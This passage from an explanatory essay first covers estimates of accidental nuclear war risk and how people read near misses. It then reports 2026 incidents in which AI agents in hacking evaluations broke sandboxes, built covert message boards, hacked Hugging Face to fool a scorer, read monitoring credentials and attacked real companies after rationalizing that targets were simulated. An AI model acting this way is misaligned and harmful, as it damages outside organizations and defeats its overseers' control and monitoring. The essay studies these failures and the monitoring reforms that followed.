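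With a uniform prior, going from 13 close calls to the 60 incidents of Baum and colleagues barely changes the estimated yearly risk, because each extra escape makes the next close call look safer. With Beta(1, 99), the yearly risk more than triples. The length of the list therefore matters most to people who already think that each close call was fairly safe. They could reasonably reply that many of the 60 were mild and deserve a lower prior. The 13 are not equally dangerous either, nor are they independent, since four belong to one crisis. The list also stops in 2002, while the period used to calculate the yearly risk runs to 2026.

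### Estimates built from the steps to a launch

Engineers also study disasters that have never happened by working out the sequences of events that could lead to them and estimating how likely each step is, as Martin Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) applied this method to a nuclear war that the United States or Russia starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They drew a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to such a war.

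The main path begins with a false sign of attack. Officers must take it seriously enough to call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, and a leader must then order a launch before learning that the alarm is false. For the first step, the researchers had NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which show 43 to 255 worrying display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences each year. They added a separate path for crises, when officers might believe weaker evidence, and assumed that the most likely rate was about two crises a century. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for each step at random from the range they considered credible.

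The median yearly risk was 0.9 per cent and the mean was 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. Under the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

These figures depend on the same prior as the 1.1 per cent above, so they don't independently support it. Nobody has launched missiles on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues used a uniform prior for the chance that a leader would. They knew of one case in which an alarm had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With that prior, one case without a launch gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would fire. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin that day, there is no such case, and the average chance becomes one in two. Few people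 who have studied Soviet or American leaders would accept either number.

The uniform prior also affects how much the estimated risk falls when equipment improves. When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms did, because fewer harmless alarms meant less evidence that officers would handle the next one well.

Some of their other assumptions probably make the estimate too high and others too low. They assumed that Russian procedures match American ones and allow a launch before the first warhead lands, whereas Podvig describes a Soviet plan to wait for explosions. But they also left out many ways a war could start, including accidental and unauthorized launches. They advised readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from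 each other's coasts, warning times would be longer and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. That comparison is more useful than either figure because both depend on the same doubtful guess about what a leader would do.

Other estimates are similar. According to Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, Hellman puts the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war at roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent, and the forecaster Nate Silver uses 0.35 per cent for a large-scale one. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because both estimates cover nuclear war from any cause and because Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman. Five years later, Baum and Barrett helped build a broader model with 14 scenarios but declined to give a total probability, because that would have required "considerable guesswork". RAND found that the American government does not seem to have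 a regular method of its own for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

Some scholars think it is a mistake to estimate probabilities from the close calls at all. Kalanyos argues that luck lies outside what anyone can predict or control, so a writer who turns it into a probability is no longer describing luck. Katzenstein likewise separates risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot, and thinks that students of nuclear crises have paid too much attention to risk. They are right that a precise figure can hide how many possible failures nobody has identified. Before 1979, hardly any fault tree would have included a test program that fed a simulated attack to the live screens. But luck can be uncontrollable and still have a probability that is easy to calculate, as it does in roulette. A government deciding where to send its submarines also has to judge which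 choice is safer, whether or not it uses numbers.

### Missing records and missing observers

All these calculations depend on a list of close calls that governments have partly concealed. Soviet officers long kept quiet about B-59. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use data about 30 years old. The public knows little about incidents in China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn against taking that silence as a sign of safety. Borrie argues that confidence in nuclear weapons rests on questionable assumptions, including the belief that nobody has come close to using them since 1945.

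Secrecy hides safeguards as well as failures, so it can make the past look more dangerous than it was, or safer. Petrov's alarm at Serpukhov-15 seemed more dangerous before Podvig explained the safeguards between it and a launch. Witnesses and officials can also gain from telling a dramatic story, as Yeltsin may have done with his briefcase. New documents have therefore raised estimates of the danger for B-59 and lowered them for Serpukhov-15. Hidden close calls probably outnumber invented ones, because the people involved usually have more to lose than to gain from publicity, but there is no way to check.

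Selection also skews the record because only survivors can write history. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper about disasters that could end humanity. If half of 200 Earth-like planets suffered such a disaster, and historians remained on only one in ten of those, there would be historians on 110 planets, and the records on only 10 of those planets would show a disaster. The historians would conclude that the danger had been about one in eleven, when it was one in two. Pelopidas makes a related complaint about a "survivability bias" in nuclear scholarship.

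The effect is large only if a disaster leaves almost nobody alive. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, and at least some of them would write about it. Most nuclear wars between India and Pakistan, or between the superpowers in 1962, would have left people who knew about them. If historians survived on 90 of the 100 planets that had a war, 90 of the 190 planets with historians would have a war in their records. That is 47 per cent, close to the true half. For this reason alone, the shadow can hide only a small part of the risk of nuclear war, though it could hide more of the risk that such a war ends humanity.

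Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and denies that the historical record is biased in this way at all. An example from the philosopher John Leslie helps show why someone might agree. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears them all fire and finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people who find themselves alive after 81 years have some evidence that the danger was low. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the prisoner's inference seems sound, and if it is, the upper bound of 3.6 per cent stands.

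Someone who fully accepts the shadow can still learn from close calls. If they arrive at random and each has the same chance of ending in disaster, the number that end well does not depend on the number that end badly. Survivors would therefore see the usual number of narrow escapes. They could infer how often the danger arises, but not how dangerous each occasion was, which is what the prior had to supply.

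### How people read near misses

People who run hazardous technology also have to interpret close calls, and psychologists have tested how well they do it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, published the best-known experiments in 2008. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped a review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft still worked because the sun happened to be in the right place. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed.

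The manager's decisions were identical in all three versions, and only chance separated the near miss from the failure. Participants nevertheless judged the manager by the outcome, rating the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a probable dust storm. All knew that a severe storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, against 13 per cent of the others. Those who knew about the earlier storms accepted the 40 per cent figure but felt more comfortable with it. This is normalization of deviance on a small scale, and it resembles the reasoning that kept older American warheads in service.

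The experiments are weaker evidence about the dispute between Lewis and Tertrais. The participants driving the rover knew the odds, so earlier escapes gave them no reason to take a bigger risk. Nobody knows the odds that a nuclear close call will lead to war, so a run of escapes should lower the estimate somewhat, as it does in the Bayesian calculation. An analyst reassured by 81 years without a nuclear war is not necessarily making the participants' mistake, but it would be a mistake to treat each escape as a success and stop asking what caused it.

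The way a near miss is described affects the lesson people take from it. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who heard only that a house had escaped earlier storms became less willing to protect it. The effect faded or reversed when the description included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that had crushed a neighbour's car. Tinsley later discussed nuclear and other technological risks in *Lessons learned in blood*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The official reports on Falling Leaves left out the false warning about Tampa, which, judging by the hurricane experiments, was the detail most likely to make readers careful.

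## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests

Between late May and early July 2026, staff at OpenAI, a frontier AI developer, noticed three times that AI agents in its research systems were doing things they were not supposed to do. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. The agents had not yet caused serious harm, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic searched its own records because of the news and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organizations.

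Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, which they do before deciding what safeguards a model needs. An *evaluation run* is one session in which an AI model attempts a test task in an environment meant to be sealed off. Testers switch off some of the released product's safeguards to measure everything the model can do, so the safety of outsiders depends heavily on the environment staying sealed.

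### Three warnings at OpenAI

The trouble began in training, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. On May 12, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that were supposed to work separately began using the store to exchange messages. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet during tasks that did not allow it.

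Around that date, an internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access, but this led to no wider response. The second warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. They saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The alert may have seemed less alarming because the agents were expected to hack as part of the test.

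The agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, and they kept it for another week. Late on July 4, their heavy traffic caused the store to fail. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorized user account and took the store offline. They closed the gap that the agents had used, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, unintentionally erasing the message board. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. On July 7, OpenAI let its hacking tests resume.

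The repair was reasonable for a fault in one piece of software, but it did not address the agents' habit of looking for ways around restrictions. The people who had seen that habit were apparently not the ones deciding whether to restart. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

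### The intrusion into Hugging Face

By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. Later that day they set up new message boards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside study of the incident, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the largest board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with more safeguards.

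Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

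Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

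Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network. On July 19, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate. Within three hours, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in on its systems, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in the following day.

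OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, which it considered riskier, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the earlier version might not have done as well, and the new one might miss a different kind of attack.

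### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

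OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out both the sighting in late May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, nearly all about the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what fell outside the agreement, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

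The researchers also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own staff from using as well. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and could not rule out that some had misled them on purpose.

METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced what it edited and redacted. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent inquiry. The outside evidence about what the agents did from July 7 to 13 is strong, but the reader has a point about the organizational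 questions, because only OpenAI has described what its staff saw in May and June and why they let the work continue.

### An open connection at Anthropic

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests. It stopped all of them that day after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents by July 24. Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organizations on July 27 and published the findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

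Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to get past a barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company had checked carefully enough to notice. In early August, Meta disclosed a similar case, which it also traced to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

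The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which makes such rare events easy to miss. If it had sampled one run in a hundred, for example, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six.

The July search was also incomplete because it relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts of runs that had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. Anthropic described all four in September, after a search that covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned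 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features. It was worried about well-equipped attackers and the growing number of agents working in its own systems. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

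### How three Claude models treated real targets

Each incident disclosed in July involved a different model, and the models responded differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials, and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. It eventually wrote in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

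Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site where programmers share code. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it was using wasn't real, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

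The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its intended target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the system was real and unrelated to the test.

Anthropic noted that only the newest model stopped on its own and that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warned against reading much into three cases. That caution is justified because the models had different tasks and different clues. Mythos 5 apparently had the clearest early warning that it might do real harm, and it also took unauthorized actions in a separate British government test.

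In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on operations and the software connecting Claude to its tools than on the models' alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend). It argued that Claude had done what its testers asked while holding a false belief they had given it. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic's argument explains how Claude reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after writing that its target was real.

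On August 31 Anthropic revised its explanation. It still described a failure of operational security, but added that the models had two faults. They engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting new evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

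An experiment described in the August post supports the revised view. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, much as OpenAI's agents had done. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went nearly as far. The experiment suggests that flawed training can make a model reckless, but it does not prove that such training caused the real incidents. If it did, the organization is still partly to blame, because its staff choose and check the training tasks.

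### How long the pauses lasted

Both companies stopped work they wanted to continue. The table gives the main measures and dates, taken from the two Anthropic posts, the technical report, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Company and measure | Start | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: block on ExploitGym tests | July 20 | By September 1, its hardest tasks were back in use in a simulation |
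| OpenAI: shutdown of the research model behind the attack | July 20 to 29, in stages | OpenAI has announced no plan to bring it back |
| OpenAI: pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Soon after the incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: hold on its largest reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic: halt to its own hacking tests | July 23 | Briefly; they were running again by August 31 |
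| Anthropic: halt to partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | July 23 | They had resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic: pause in higher-risk training tasks | After the incidents | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |

In a July 28 update to its first statement about the incident, OpenAI said it had encrypted the research model and cut off its own researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had reported by July 23 that all work with that family of models had stopped, but staff found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

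OpenAI also delayed Astra, the model it planned to release next. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with little human help. It slowed work on the model and told the White House the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

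On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Astra was OpenAI's most capable hacking model, and its release began about six weeks after the company linked the attack to its own agents.

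OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but according to the technical report, another research model in Astra's family took part in the break-in to OpenAI's own network on July 19. In OpenAI's simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, though the simulation tested for behaviour that OpenAI had specifically trained Astra to avoid.

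Anthropic announced no delay to any model. It was offering a newer model than Fable 5 by September 3, when *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) mentioned a price for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had once promised to pause training models it could not control, but it weakened that promise in February. In August it said it wanted the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way of slowing down together. As of August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

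The pauses are evidence of leaders' restraint, because they delayed valuable research and a major product. They were also short, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. On August 26, OpenAI said its largest training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later.

### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's most important reform addresses the decision made on June 27. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they now page staff from the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also setting out who can stop a run and who can approve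 a restart, which suggests that this had been unclear. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Anthropic built a system that detects when an agent appears to be trying to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its partners to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. Partners should now write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

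These measures still depend on people taking alarms seriously. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and fixed those tasks before returning them to training. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

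The monitors also rely partly on models being open in their written reasoning. If training penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic therefore tries not to reward or penalize the chain of thought, but in the spring it found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. OpenAI's monitors also examine agents' actions, which gives some protection, but those actions can be harder to interpret when the reasoning leaves out their purpose.

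## Governments that test and use AI: a British evaluation and the Minab strike

OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of AI agents while competing to release new models. Two cases from 2026 give only limited support to the hope that governments might take more care because they have no model to sell. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organizations. On February 28, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab during a bombing campaign that the American military had planned with AI's help.

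### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents attempt a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in 44 runs. The institute found no evidence of real harm. The most serious attempt, against a public software project, failed because a human maintainer refused to cooperate.

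Staff had deliberately given these agents internet access, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and to make the test reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The institute restricted network access in its other kinds of test. It had accepted the risk of an open connection for hacking tests when models were weaker, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

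OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the unauthorized actions in the British test began on July 25. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an environment that was meant to be sealed, so the cases differ, but the news gave the British testers good reason to revisit their own setup, which was not sealed at all.

The institute's instructions to the agents also had faults. In some runs, a mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had broken rules on internet access, but the institute says that nobody had specifically told the agents what to avoid online. It had assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told.

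On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute published its account a week later. It responded much better than OpenAI had in June, when staff saw agents misbehaving and let the run continue. But the alarm came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days.

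The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep hacking tests offline by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond the test's limits. The institute, a government laboratory that exists partly to check on companies, may therefore have to meet Anthropic's safety conditions.

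Outside researchers disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety group Apollo Research, replied that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behaviour and still can't. Mitchell is right about the open connection and the missing limits. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, and better instructions about the task would not have prevented that. Hobbhahn's remark applies equally to Waltz's argument that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons.

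According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' models. That is hard to believe of the British test, since the institute's account is mostly a list of its own mistakes. But the account comes from the institute itself, which declined to be interviewed by *Scientific American* and in August was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR.

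### What is established about Minab

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school late in the morning, while teachers were sending children home because the war had begun. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor put the toll at 156.

The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military, and had once been part of that base, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The change was visible from above, with separate entrances appearing between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Any target record that still listed the building as part of the base was therefore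 about ten years out of date.

The American government has said little officially. As of June it had not admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. President Trump said the attack was not done "on purpose", according to Amnesty International USA. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile.

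American officials have been more open about their use of AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that it also runs Anthropic's Claude. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and reportedly 13,000 by April 6. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first targets in advance, so the 86-second average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Even so, a campaign this large needs an extremely low error rate. If one target in a thousand rested on an outdated record that nobody caught, 13,000 targets would include about 13 such mistakes.

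No public evidence establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that Claude had any part in that strike.

### What officials told reporters

Almost everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, some of them told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error. In July, three sources told CNN that officers had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The news outlet The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note that the site was a school.

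People did review the targets. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would have looked at them again in the last day or two before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to ask. Their check was therefore much weaker than the one during the NORAD false alarms, when officers could compare the computer's warning with direct sensor data.

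These accounts agree that the intelligence was old but differ over how much to blame AI. Semafor's sources blame people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the causes officials have given to the press, but former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do. That may be true, because software can process a wrong record exactly as designed. But the software also made it possible to approve hundreds of targets a day, and officers who have to work at that pace have less time to question any one target.

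Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the models were used. He may well be right that a person approved the strike, since every press account describes human review. But the principle does not cover how much time that person had or whether the information was correct. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, made a similar point about the number of targets: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

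In at least one dispute, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its AI than the US government did. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

### A disaster, not a close call

Nothing stopped the failure at Minab, and more than 150 people died, so there is no doubt that the mistake could kill. Analysts still argue about how near nuclear close calls such as Petrov's alarm came to war. But the Minab strike is known because of its outcome, so it can't show how often reviewers caught similar mistakes among the other targets.

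If the press accounts are right, the strike is strong evidence of a failure of organizational control. American leaders presumably did not want to hit a school, and someone in the system had recorded what the building was, but the people who approved the attack either never received the warning or were not persuaded by it. Leaders also contributed by starting the war and wanting it fought fast. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy. The Pentagon had also been preparing a plan to reduce civilian deaths, but Trump officials sidelined it in 2025, according to ProPublica. Nobody knows whether that plan would have saved the school, but sidelining it removed one source of scrutiny just before the pace of targeting rose.

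We cannot conclude from the Minab case that AI caused the disaster. An outdated record could have led to the same strike in a slower war. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and later investigations blamed overwhelmed people. AI might have helped at Minab, since software could compare each target with public maps and flag a school for human review. But the military would have to ask for that, and Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found no sign that the technology had reduced civilian harm.

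Lewis thinks the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Pentagon did investigate the strike, but the public has not seen the findings. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Members of Congress say that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it ever since, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and a Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel budget until he complied. On November 26, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released any findings. AISI took a week to publish its mistakes, though it had far less to lose, since its agents had killed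 nobody and it faced no war crimes allegations. The Pentagon's delay leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the military has corrected its records or its procedures.

### Human control over nuclear launches

Several governments have promised to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for deliberate human action in carrying out that decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.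 These commitments would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they do not keep AI out of the systems that detect an attack or summarize intelligence for the president. A president with a few minutes to decide would depend on those systems even more than the officers who reviewed the target at Minab depended on their records.

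## Which nuclear failure patterns carry over to AI developers and governments

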